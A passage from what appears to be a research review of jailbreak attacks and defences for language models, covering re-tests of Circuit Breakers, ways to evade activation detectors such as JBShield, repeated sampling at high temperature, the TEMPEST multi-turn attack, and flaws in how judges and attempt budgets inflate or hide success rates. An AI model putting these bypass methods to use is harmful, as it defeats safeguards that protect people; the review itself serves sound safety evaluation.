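A month later, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) published the first re-test, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*. They repeated the attack that perturbs the model's embeddings, which had succeeded 9.6% of the time in the original evaluation. A better optimiser and a different starting point raised the success rate to 51.7%, and also sampling up to 20 replies per request raised it to 100%. The same attack succeeded every time against Llama 2, Vicuna and Mistral too, so the results show that the original test was too weak, not that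 Circuit Breakers is worse than other training.

*REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) stayed closer to attacks that use ordinary text. It kept GCG's search method but optimised for how harmful the model's actual replies were, instead of for a fixed affirmative opening. On 200 HarmBench requests, this raised the success rate against Circuit Breakers (RR) from 2% to 23%. The new attack succeeded on 73% of requests against the undefended model, so the defence still blocked most of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

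In a further run, the success rate against RR reached 50%, but only on requests where ordinary GCG had already broken the undefended model. That would be about 70 of the 200 requests, so the 50% is not comparable with the 23%. RR tended to stutter late in its replies, and some of the answers counted as successes may have been of limited use.

Two other groups used attacks not designed to defeat Circuit Breakers. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) reports that automated Crescendo conversations succeeded against the defended model 54.2% of the time over ten harmful goals, only slightly less often than against the original model. In the comparison that produced their DAT results, Hu and colleagues found that prompts sampled from a diffusion model broke RR on 92% of requests, and an attack that tries many random alterations of the same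 prompt broke it on 56%.

| Source | Attack on Circuit Breakers | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Zou, Phan and colleagues | Plain requests and nine attacks, average | 3.8% |
| Schwinn and Geisler | Perturbed embeddings | 100% |
| Li, Han and colleagues | Human testers | 51.7% |
| *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks* | GCG with a new objective | 23% |
| *A Representation Engineering Perspective* | Crescendo | 54.2% |
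| Nasr and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| Hu and colleagues | Prompts from a diffusion model | 92% |

The papers used different requests and judges and allowed different numbers of attempts, so their success rates can't be used to rank the attacks. But their results for ordinary GCG agree closely. Zou, Phan and colleagues measured a success rate of 2.5%, and three of the later papers reported between 2% and 3%. The original GCG figure was correct and reproducible, but it doesn't measure how well the model resists attacks in general.

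### Later tests of latent-space and conversational defences

The diffusion attack that defeated targeted LAT in Hu and colleagues' comparison also defeated MixAT, which trains on a combination of text attacks and perturbed embeddings. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it succeeded against MixAT 77% of the time, while GCG and PAIR succeeded at most 4% of the time.

The diffusion attack wasn't adapted to either defence, and many of its prompts worked on several models. A defence can therefore fail against an attacker who knows nothing about it if the defence's training and tests left out that kind of attack.

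Other defences monitor the model's activations for signs of an attack without changing its weights. One of these, JBShield, checks for a signal of harmful content and a signal of a jailbreak attempt, and flags a prompt only if both are strong. An attacker can therefore evade it by weakening either signal.

The JBShield paper reported that an adaptive attack never succeeded on Llama-3-8B. That attack weakened the harmful-content signal but strengthened the other signal, which an attacker doesn't need to do. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) presents a better attack, which had an average success rate of 46.2% over five configurations and 53.4% in the strongest. Against the full system, which also tries to correct the model's activations, it reached 30.7%. A test can therefore be adaptive and still be weak, particularly when the people who built the defence also designed the attack.

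Derya and Sunar then proposed their own detector. It measures how closely a prompt's activations align with the refusal direction at several layers and token positions, and flags patterns unlike those of ordinary harmless or harmful prompts. When they attacked it with full knowledge of how it worked, the best attack succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computation.

This is one of the better results for a defence, but it comes from the detector's own designers. They acknowledge that earlier researchers had bypassed similar detectors of unusual activations. They argue that theirs is harder to fool because an attacker has to suppress refusal while keeping the refusal pattern normal, and these aims conflict. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) reports a similar result for another detector. Adaptive attacks reached an average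 success rate of 0.74 against earlier defences, while the new detector remained effective. The paper can only conjecture why, and its adaptive tests covered one attack method on Llama 2.

There is less evidence on defences that train on whole conversations. Li, Han and colleagues ran their study before MTSA, MUSE-D and ShallowDefend existed, and neither Nasr and colleagues nor Hu and colleagues tested them. The comparisons by He and colleagues and by Ma and colleagues include some of these methods, but both groups were proposing alternatives.

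Two newer training methods did well in their designers' own tests. *MAGIC* (2026) trains a model against an attacker that keeps learning. It reports much better resistance to X-Teaming, a harder test than replayed scripts, even though MAGIC's own attacker was not fine-tuned on multi-turn conversations. *TRACE* (2026), a different system from He and colleagues' attack program of the same name, trains a model to reason about where a conversation is heading. It reports nearly the same robustness on two models across seven attacks. Neither method has yet had the kind of outside test that exposed weaknesses in Circuit Breakers.

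One way around the problem of failed searches would be to prove a limit on how often any attack can succeed. This is harder than it looks for conversations, because an attacker can use early turns to make later ones more dangerous, so the turns are not independent. If a model is safe on 99% of turns, we therefore can't multiply that rate across ten turns to conclude that it will be safe throughout about 90% of ten-turn conversations.

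*Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) rejects simple multiplication as a valid guarantee against adaptive attackers. It groups conversations into types and bounds the risk based on how safety persists from turn to turn. This guarantee holds only if its assumptions do. The paper derives its types from 500 harmless conversations, and an attacker has an incentive to steer towards conversations unlike them.

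### Does it matter if an attack is expensive?

Defenders can reply that many of these attackers are unrealistic. Zou, Phan and colleagues say so about the embedding attack in their own tests, and Schwinn and Geisler agree for closed models, because outsiders can't alter their embeddings. The reinforcement-learning attacker that Nasr and colleagues used ran 32 sessions of five attempts for each request, and received scores tailored to the defence. A customer who did this might soon lose their account. Li, Han and colleagues say that human testing costs orders of magnitude more than automated attacks, and suggest that future defences might limit how many queries a user can send.

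On this view, a defence is worthwhile if it makes attacks slower, more expensive or easier to notice, even if a determined attacker eventually succeeds. Nasr and colleagues partly agree, saying that filters are easy to deploy and can stop unsophisticated attackers. But they aimed to find out whether the defences work at all, not how expensive they are to break. They also distinguish defences that are expensive to break from those that are practically impossible to break. Breaking good encryption would take more computation than anyone has, whereas many attackers could afford to break a defence that falls to a cluster of ordinary GPUs within a day.

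The detector from Derya and Sunar gives an idea of how much computing time an attacker would need. If the thirteenfold increase applies to the 20 minutes that Mazeika and colleagues gave for one GCG prompt, an attempt would take a little over four hours. At a success rate of 7%, one success would take about 62 processor-hours on average, or about eight hours on eight processors. This is only an average, and an attacker who wants the answer to one particular request might never get it.

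The extra effort is also less likely to deter attackers if they only have to make it once. The templates found by Goel and colleagues worked on many new questions, so one difficult search can supply many jailbreaks that take little further effort. With an open model, the attacker can also search privately, where no company can limit the queries or close the account. Making attacks harder protects best when a company runs the model itself, watches for repeated attempts and can fix a weakness before the jailbreak spreads.

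## Studies of the measurement itself: judges, attempts and settings

The success rates that different papers measured against Circuit Breakers could not be compared directly. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 study why such comparisons go wrong. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write the usual success rate as

$$\widehat{\mathrm{ASR}}_{J,K}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\exists\,t\le K:\ J(q_i,y_{it})=1\big]$$

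There are $n$ requests, and $y_{it}$ is the target model's answer to request $q_i$ on attempt $t$. A request counts as broken if the judge $J$ accepts any of up to $K$ answers. The result therefore depends on the choice of judge, the number of attempts and the model's settings, which determine how much its answers vary from one attempt to the next.

### Three judges, three rankings

Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three small open models (Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B), using 50 requests from AdvBench, and scored the results with three judges. The first is keyword matching, which only looks for refusal phrases. The second is a classifier fine-tuned on human preferences between pairs of answers, which gives each answer a risk score. The third is a general model, Qwen3-30B, which follows StrongREJECT's written instructions.

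Under those instructions, the judge decides whether the answer is a refusal ($r=1$) or not ($r=0$), and rates how specific ($s$) and how convincing ($c$) it is, each from 1 to 5. The score is

$$z=(1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}$$

A refusal therefore scores 0, and the best possible answer scores 1. Nguyen and colleagues count anything above 0.5 as a success, so an answer rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness succeeds with 0.625, while one rated 3 for both fails with 0.5. Neither rating measures whether the answer is correct.

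The table gives the success rates over all three models, which makes 150 cases per attack.

| Attack | Keyword matching | Fine-tuned classifier | Qwen3 with StrongREJECT criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
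| AutoDAN (genetic search) | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| PAP (persuasion) | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| In-context examples | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |

The low-resource attack translates a request into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani, languages with relatively little training text, and translates the answers back into English. It ranks first under two judges and last under the third. When Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final answers from Vicuna, they found that 31 only repeated the request in English. Keyword matching gave the attack a 100% success rate on Vicuna, but most of those successes are probably false, because an answer that repeats the request contains neither a refusal phrase nor any help.

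Neither the classifier nor Qwen3 was consistently stricter. The classifier accepted none of the DeepInception answers and most of the translated ones, while Qwen3 did roughly the opposite. Without human labels for the individual answers, we can't tell how many of these disagreements are errors and how many reflect different definitions of success. Nguyen and colleagues also did not repeat the whole experiment, and they say their code for rescaling scores and selecting answers still needs checking. Besides judging answers, Qwen3-30B wrote PAP's prompts and guided PAIR's search. The differences of 60 or 90 percentage points are too large for these problems to explain, but the exact order in the last column is uncertain.

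Changing the judge can also change which model appears safer. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) cite an earlier attack on two Claude models. With a rule-based judge, the measured success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but with a judge based on ChatGPT it was 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet.

### How often judges are wrong

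Measuring a judge's errors requires answers that people have labelled. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) used 596 answers from the set that HarmBench's developers built to validate their classifier. Three people labelled each answer, and Gao took the majority verdict as correct. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags.

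Gao's figures imply that about 45% of the answers were harmful. The last column shows the success rate each judge would have reported for the same answers, based on that estimate.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Implied success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
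| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

The dedicated classifier flags nearly all the harmful answers but also about 16% of the harmless ones. Phi-3.5-mini flags about 13% of the harmless answers and misses just over a third of the harmful ones. The two Qwen models flag at most about 1% of the harmless answers but miss more than four fifths of the harmful ones.

These results probably don't apply to every language-model judge. Gao tested three small open models with a single untuned prompt, and did not test GPT-4o, which graded many of the experiments described earlier. The test set may also favour the classifier it was built for. But other models have shown low recall too. Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026), in *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, asked three newer models, with 8 to 12 billion parameters, whether each of 596 HarmBench answers complied with the request. The models' recall was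 1%, 3% and 59%. Both studies used short prompts, so better instructions might improve recall considerably.

Gao suggests that papers multiply the reported success rate by the judge's precision, which removes the false positives. This does not restore the harmful answers that the judge missed. If $A$ is the reported rate and $\alpha$ the true one, the full correction is

$$\alpha=A\times\frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}$$

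For Phi-3.5-mini, this turns 36% back into 45%. But precision depends on how common harmful answers are, so a figure from one dataset may be badly wrong on another. Suppose a well-defended model gives harmful answers to only 2% of requests and the classifier keeps the same error rates. It would flag about 18% of answers as harmful, nearly all of them wrongly, and multiplying by 0.835 would still leave 15%.

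A judge's error rates also depend on the kind of answer it scores. When Li, Han and colleagues ran GPTFuzzer against the latent-trained model under HarmBench's default settings, they measured a success rate of 0%. A classifier that wrongly flagged 16% of plain refusals could not have produced that result. The classifier's false positives must be concentrated among less clear-cut answers, so researchers need to check their judge on the answers from their own experiment.

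### Reconstructing the request

Davis and colleagues propose a judge, called the semantic reconstruction game, that doesn't have to decide in one step whether an answer complies. A language model sees only the answer and writes down the request it would satisfy, ignoring anything the answer merely mentions or declines to provide. If the answer contains nothing else, the attack has failed.

Otherwise, the model writes five decoys, which are requests that resemble the original but ask for something different. It then compares the reconstruction with each decoy and picks the one that asks for the same thing as the original, or neither. The attack counts as successful if the model picks the reconstruction in most of the five comparisons.

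On the HarmBench answers, the game had an average error of 0.224 against the human labels, compared with 0.389 for the direct question and 0.405 for the StrongREJECT instructions. Its results also depended less on the choice of judging model. For I-GCG, an improved version of GCG, the direct question gave success rates of 6%, 10% and 88% with the three judging models, while the game gave 36%, 42% and 48%. Because the judging model was also used in the attacks, each figure comes from a separate run, and some of the variation may come from the attack itself.

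The game makes few false accusations but misses many real jailbreaks. Its precision on HarmBench was 85% to 89%, and its recall was 39% to 71%. The main cause is that some harmful answers do not contain enough information to reconstruct the request. Davis and colleagues describe the effect with a bound on the true success rate $\varphi$:

$$\frac{r-b}{1-b}\ \le\ \varphi\ \le\ \frac{r}{1-a}$$

Here $r$ is the share of answers from which the game recovers the request, after correcting for mistakes in the comparisons. The error rates are $a$, the share of complying answers that hide the request, and $b$, the share of non-complying answers that reveal it. In a separate test on SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of refusals, $a$ averaged about 0.4 and $b$ was at most a few per cent. With $r=0.40$, $a=0.4$ and $b=0.02$, the true compliance rate could be from 39% to 67%.

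Davis and colleagues accept this bias because they believe most published success rates are too high. The bias makes the game a reasonable check on a claimed attack but a poor one on a claimed defence, and they warn against using it alone to certify that a model is safe. They did not compare it with trained classifiers. In Gao's test, the HarmBench classifier had much higher recall at only slightly lower precision.

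### More attempts, higher rates

If each attempt at a request succeeds independently with probability $p$, the probability of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

$$P(\text{success within }K)=1-(1-p)^K$$

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p=0.01$, the chance of at least one success is about 60% after 90 attempts, the number of queries PAIR's standard setting allows, and about 98% after 400. The chance rises only because there are more attempts, not because the attack improves.

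The formula is inaccurate when attempts depend on one another. An adaptive attacker such as PAIR uses each failure to revise its next prompt, so $p$ may rise during the attack. If a model is set to give its most likely answer every time, repeating the same prompt does not raise the chance of success.

The formula also applies to one request at a time, so using the average $p$ for a whole test set overestimates the result when some requests are harder than others. Suppose $p$ is 0.02 for half of the requests and zero for the rest. The average is still 0.01, but 90 attempts now break only 42% of the requests, because the second half can't be broken. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar gap with DeepInception, which broke 32% of requests on Vicuna with one answer each. Five independent answers at that rate would break 85%, but the measured figure was 66%.

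That measurement came from an experiment on search settings. DeepInception originally had one answer per request, while rewriting, which has the target model rephrase the request repeatedly, had five separate searches of up to five rounds each. Rewriting led by 64% to 32%. Nguyen and colleagues then gave DeepInception five answers and cut rewriting to a single search of up to five rounds, and DeepInception led by 66% to 16%. A ranking at one budget may therefore not hold at another. The experiment does not show which attack is better, because the change also left rewriting with fewer starting points, and equal numbers of answers do not mean equal computation.

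Published comparisons sometimes allow one method many more attempts than another. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a 2023 paper that reported success rates on Llama 2 13B of 89% for its own method, Generation Exploitation, and 31% for GCG. Generation Exploitation sampled eight answers under each of 49 settings, and a scoring model chose the best of the 392. GCG got one answer per request. Even if each attempt had only a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 independent attempts would succeed about 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one.

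Judge errors accumulate in the same way. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, independently each time, it will wrongly count about 40% of requests as broken after 50 attempts.

### How the model samples its answers

A language model gives every possible next token a score, turns the scores into probabilities and usually picks a token at random according to them. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ the temperature, then

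$$P(i)=\frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j\exp(z_j/T)}$$

Suppose a reply can begin only with a refusal or with a compliant word, and the refusal's score is 5 points higher. The model chooses the compliant word about 0.7% of the time at a temperature of 1, and 7.6% of the time at 2. Over 50 attempts, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increases the chance of at least one compliant opening from 29% to 98%. A real model's answers also become less coherent at high temperatures, so not all of these openings would lead to useful answers.

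Chouldechova and colleagues sampled Llama 2 models 49 times per request under each of 49 settings. The success rate for a single answer stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the rate for the best of 49 answers rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, some requests became less likely to succeed on any one attempt, but others went from almost no chance to a small one.

Two sets of requests can have the same success rate with one answer per request but very different rates with more answers. In an extreme case, if 20% of requests always succeed and the rest never do, the success rate is 20% with either one answer or 49. If every request succeeds 20% of the time, the rate is still 20% with one answer but almost 100% with 49.

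Repeated sampling can get a model to comply with harmful requests without any jailbreak. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 7B each of their 50 requests 100 times, with the wording unchanged. The temperature was 0.8, the default in Ollama, a popular program for running open models. With one answer per request, the success rate was zero under all three judges. With 100, it was 100% by keyword matching, 80% by the classifier and 50% by Qwen3 with the StrongREJECT criteria.

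The 100% means only that each request received at least one answer without a listed refusal phrase, and some of those answers were incoherent. The 50% is also uncertain. If Qwen3 judged all 100 answers to each request, a false-positive rate of 0.7% per answer would be enough to produce it even with no real successes, assuming independent errors. One of the researchers read the answers and, in an informal check without written criteria, estimated that about 42% of requests had a real success. This suggests that many of the successes were genuine.

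Nguyen and colleagues suggest that safety training may make harmful answers improbable without ruling them out. Their experiment supports this for one model from 2023, but doesn't show that every request would eventually succeed.

Jailbreaks should also have to outperform repeating the plain request. In a large comparison of 17 attacks on Llama 2 7B, the best reached a success rate of 88% with about 50 attempts, and many stayed below 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 requests unaltered, 50 times each at a temperature of 2, and got 83%. Their judge was not identical, so the five-point difference means little. If an attack scores 60% with 50 attempts, its prompts may contribute nothing.

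The 83% partly reflects the requests themselves, which the earlier comparison had described as violations of company policy. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues found that, of the ten requests about political activity, only one would clearly break OpenAI's policy if fulfilled, seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. A model that answers such requests is not necessarily unsafe, even if the judge is accurate.

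### What the errors do to claims about attacks and defences

Let TPR be the share of harmful answers a judge flags and FPR the share of harmless ones. For a single attempt per request, the expected success rate is

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}]=\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

Suppose an attack's true success rate is 60% on an ordinary model and 10% after a defence. The table applies the error rates implied by Gao's figures to these two rates. The last column is the relative reduction, $(\alpha-\alpha_d)/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ and $\alpha_d$ are the success rates before and after the defence.

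| Judge | Before the defence | After the defence | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 60% | 10% | 83% |
| HarmBench classifier | 65% | 24% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11% | 3% | 76% |

False positives inflate the attack's measured success rate, especially where the attack mostly fails. After the defence, the classifier gives a success rate of 24%, but over half of those successes are false positives. Such a judge makes the results look better in a paper that proposes an attack and usually makes them look worse in one that proposes a defence.

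Missed harm has the opposite effect. With Qwen2.5-7B as the judge, a paper could report that its defence had reduced attack success to 3% when 10% of requests still got a harmful answer. The relative reduction is distorted much less, because the judge misses a similar share of the harmful answers before and after the defence is applied. A reported rate near zero is therefore less reliable than a large relative reduction, unless the paper also reports the judge's recall.

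All of this assumes that the judge makes the same errors on both models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two models with the same true success rate of 50% and a judge that is 80% accurate on each. The measured rate is 60% for the first model, where most of the judge's errors are false positives, and 46% for the second, where it misses more harm. Training can create such a difference by changing a model's style. This could have happened to Sheshadri and colleagues, who doubted their own grader because it may have counted evasive replies as compliance.

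Testing with only a few attempts per request makes defences look better than they are, even if the judge is perfect. In the next table, a defence reduces the chance that each attempt succeeds from 20% to 1% for every request.

| Attempts per request | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1% |
| 10 | 89% | 10% |
| 90 | nearly 100% | 60% |
| 400 | nearly 100% | 98% |

For the same defence, a test with one attempt would show a 95% reduction in attack success, while a test with 400 would show almost none. The defence makes the attacker's work about 20 times longer, but the single-attempt success rate of 1% suggests a much stronger barrier. Nguyen and colleagues recommend plotting success against the number of attempts, which would show both the low single-attempt rate and the added work.

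Chouldechova and colleagues do not apply their criticism to findings that serve only as an "existence proof" of a weakness. The errors matter for claims about how vulnerable a model is, which of two attacks is stronger or how much a defence has helped.

### Measuring more than success

Among 28 benchmarks, frameworks and surveys of jailbreaks, Xu and colleagues counted 20 that evaluated attacks by success rate alone. They propose a wider set of measures called Security Cube. For attacks, it covers the success rate, consistency over repeated runs, three measures of transfer to other models, the resources used, and how far successful prompts shift the model's internal activations compared with failed ones. For defences, it covers the relative reduction in attack success, the effect on ordinary tasks and the extra resources needed. For judges, it covers agreement with people, consistency between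 annotators and the resources used for each verdict.

One of the new measures shows whether an attack's success is concentrated on a few models. If $\alpha_i$ is its success rate on model $i$, then

$$\mathrm{CIPA}=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\frac{\alpha_i}{\sum_j\alpha_j}\right)^2$$

With ten models, the index is 0.10 if the attack works equally well on all of them and 1 if it works on only one. LLM-Adaptive, which combines a template with an optimised suffix, had an average success rate of about 58% and an index of 0.16. No single model's rate was close to that average, because the attack succeeded at least 91% of the time on six models and at most 5% of the time on the other four.

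Attacks also differ in how many tokens they use, which a success rate doesn't show. On Llama 3 8B, LLM-Adaptive succeeded 97% of the time and used about 444,000 tokens per goal, while CodeAttacker, which disguises requests as code, succeeded 57.5% of the time and used fewer than 900.

Xu and colleagues measure how well a judge agrees with people by the difference between the attack success rates found by each. This measure needs care because opposite errors cancel out. If, among 100 answers, a judge misses 20 harmful ones and wrongly flags 20 harmless ones, the two rates match although 40 verdicts are wrong.

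The stability measure has a similar weakness. Xu and colleagues report that ReNeLLM, the attack with the highest average success rate (66.6%), was also the least stable, with a score of 0.44, compared with 0.03 for LLM-Adaptive. They define the score as a standard deviation of success rates across prompts, but the published values are mostly those that ten yes-or-no trials of a single question would produce, such as 0.30 for one or nine successes and 0.50 for five. If the scores were calculated this way, an attack would get a perfect score of zero on a question whether it always succeeded or always failed. DrAttack, which splits a request into parts, scored 0.12 with an average success rate of only 26%, so some of its apparent stability may come from consistent failure.

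## Evidence from commercial models and their developers

Anyone with an account can attack a commercial model, but retraining one takes access to its weights and a lot of computing power. Attack papers therefore often target large commercial models, while papers on latent adversarial training and multi-turn safety alignment mostly use open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

### Models attacked and models defended

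The table gives examples from the experiments described so far.

| Model | Parameters | Released | Attack or defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Undisclosed | 2024 | Attack (TurboFuzzLLM, X-Teaming) |
| DeepSeek V3 | 671 billion | 2024 | Attack (X-Teaming) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Undisclosed | 2025 | Attack (X-Teaming) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Undisclosed | 2025 | Attack (He and colleagues) |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 7 billion | 2023 | Defence (targeted LAT, MTSA) |
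| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 8 billion | 2024 | Defence (targeted LAT, ReFAT, DAT, MUSE-D) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 2024 | Defence (target-free LAT, MUSE-D) |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 2025 | Defence (ShallowDefend) |
| Llama-3-70B | 70 billion | 2024 | Defence (MUSE-D) |

The division isn't complete, because attack papers also test small open models, and STREAM protected GPT-4.1 by adding a moderator instead of retraining it. But a successful attack on a commercial model, such as X-Teaming's on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, is evidence about these training methods only if the developer used them.

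It is also unclear how well the defences would work on much larger models. Wei and colleagues argued that a larger model can read more languages and encodings, so its safety training has more to cover. A larger model may also be better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, which would reduce over-refusal. In a rare comparison of two model sizes, Llama-3-70B was only a few percentage points more vulnerable than Llama-3-8B after MUSE-D training, perhaps because the training conversations came from the smaller model.

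### The TEMPEST attack on very large models

TEMPEST, a multi-turn attack by Zhou and Arel, explores several conversations in parallel. An attacking model opens a few branches, identifies how the target is resisting and chooses among seven strategies for the next message. A judge scores each reply from 1 to 10, and the program drops low-scoring branches, much as TAP discards weak prompts. Zhou and Arel reported success rates of 97% to 100% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B.

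In *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (December 2025), Young ran the TEMPEST attack on ten newer models from eight developers, using the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. For each request, the attack could open up to six initial branches of up to five turns, and only a score of 10 counted as a success. DeepSeek V3.1 wrote the attacks instead of GPT-4. Because both the attacker and the targets were new, the study tests whether the method still works but doesn't check the original figures.

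| Target | Parameters | Attack success | Messages to the target per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 675 billion | 100% | 1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12 billion | 100% | 3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 671 billion | 99% | 7 |
| GLM-4.6 | 357 billion | 99% | 24 |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 97% | 13 |
| Cogito 2.1 | 671 billion | 96% | 33 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 21 billion | 78% | 80 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 73% | 80 |
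| MiniMax M2 | 230 billion | 55% | 43 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1 trillion | 42% | 28 |

Larger models were not consistently more resistant. The attack succeeded on every request against both the smallest model and one of the largest, and Young found no significant correlation between size and success rate. Ten models from different developers are too few to rule out a modest effect. The two gpt-oss models make a better comparison because both come from OpenAI. The larger has more than five times as many parameters, but the attack succeeded on only five fewer requests against it.

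Reasoning before answering may matter more. Kimi K2 Thinking, which works through a problem step by step, resisted attacks far better than the standard Kimi K2. Young treats the pair as a controlled comparison with the same architecture and training data, but the developer, Moonshot AI, released them as separate models, so differences in later training may explain part of the gap. Cogito 2.1, which Young also lists as a reasoning model, failed on 96% of requests. TEMPEST was also not designed to exploit a model's reasoning. Young cites another attack that was, and it reduced refusals from 98% to below 2%.

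The 42% for Kimi K2 Thinking also comes from a smaller search. It received about a third as many messages as the gpt-oss models, although the most resistant model would be expected to receive the most, since TEMPEST stops working on a request once it succeeds. TEMPEST probably dropped more branches early because Kimi K2 Thinking's replies scored low, and a longer search might have raised the rate. Measured by messages per success, gpt-oss-120b was the hardest to break, at about 109 compared with 67 for Kimi K2 Thinking.

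Young reports that jailbreaking MiniMax M2 took an average of 22.7 turns, although each conversation was limited to five. That average matches the total number of stored attack messages divided by all 100 requests, including those on which the attack failed. It therefore measures how many messages the attacker sent per request, not the length of a successful conversation. The first message jailbroke Mistral Large 3 every time, so its 100% attack success rate is no evidence that continuing the conversation made the attack stronger.

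DeepSeek V3.1 was the attacker, the main judge and one of the targets. Young compared its verdicts with those of Llama Guard 3 on 500 conversations, and the two agreed on 78.8%. DeepSeek labelled 74 conversations harmful that Llama Guard labelled safe, and Llama Guard labelled 32 harmful that DeepSeek labelled safe. A judge that finds more harm makes an attack look more successful, although Young describes the bias as conservative and says it strengthens the findings. The errors are too small to explain the difference between rates of 42% and 97%, but they could change the order of models with similar rates.

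The whole experiment cost about $2,400 for 839 successes, or roughly $3 each. It shows that a cheap, published attack still worked on many large models in late 2025. However, none of the ten was a leading closed model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Most of the evidence on those models comes from their developers and a few outside testers.

### What developers report about their own models

When a company releases a major model, it usually publishes a system card, a document describing the model's safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two kinds of jailbreak test. Both target the model without the separate classifiers that OpenAI uses in its products to detect and block harmful use even when the model would comply.

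The static test replays prompts on biological, violent and cyber topics that attacking models had written to jailbreak earlier GPT models. Half come from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, which makes them a useful check on whether the training generalised. Few of the academic papers have an equivalent. But the comparison with older models favours the new one. If OpenAI collected prompts because they broke one model, a second model that was equally vulnerable, but to different prompts, would look safer when tested on them. OpenAI says it expected the older models to do badly for this reason.

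The same problem may affect a figure in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the system card. On OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%, so Astra's non-refusal rate was about a fifth of Sol's. This may be a real and large improvement, but the refusal rates do not measure how often a new attack on Astra would succeed.

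The multi-turn test is harder because the attackers change strategy in response to the model's answers. They also differ considerably from the attackers used in training. OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it gives no unsafe help in any of $n$ attempts, and measures how its success rate changes with $n$, much as Nguyen and colleagues recommend. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than earlier models on this test too, and calls the result "promising evidence of robustness generalization". It is better evidence than the static result, although outsiders can't run the same attackers or check the judge.

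Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 also gives success rates from campaigns of 200 attempts by an attacker trained with reinforcement learning, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities*. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card*, from February 2026, adds harder safeguard tests. The companies use different attackers, requests and budgets, so their rates can't be compared directly.

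### Do developers use the methods from the papers?

OpenAI attributes Astra's results to "robustness training" and new techniques, but does not explain them. In describing the jailbreak tests, it mentions attackers that generated training data, which implies some form of adversarial training. It does not name latent adversarial training or multi-turn safety alignment, or say whether its jailbreak training perturbs activations or rewards replies according to how a conversation ends. OpenAI says more about prompt injection, for which it trains the model against an automated red-teaming agent called GPT-Red.

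For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that use the model's activations to detect cyber abuse. These are detectors like JBShield, not a form of latent adversarial training.

No developer is known to have said publicly that it trained a released model with either method. This is weak evidence that none has, because companies disclose so little about their safety training. Whether Anthropic or Google uses either method is unknown. The closest known case is Cygnet, which relies partly on Circuit Breakers, but that method does not search for damaging perturbations during training.

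### Tests by outside organisations

Outside testers can apply the same attacks to models from several companies. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports the research organisation FAR.AI's estimates of what it would cost to jailbreak four models reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The security company Gray Swan measures how often single-turn and multi-turn attacks succeed in one attempt and publishes the results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. VentureBeat reports a third test, by the security company Promptfoo.

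| Tester | What the test measures | Results |
|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI, July 2026 | Estimated cost of a reliable jailbreak | Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro: under $300 each. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol: none found below $14,000 |
| Gray Swan, November 2026 | Success in one attempt, chemical weapons | GPT-6.2 Astra: 1.4%. Gemini 4 Neon: 5.7% |
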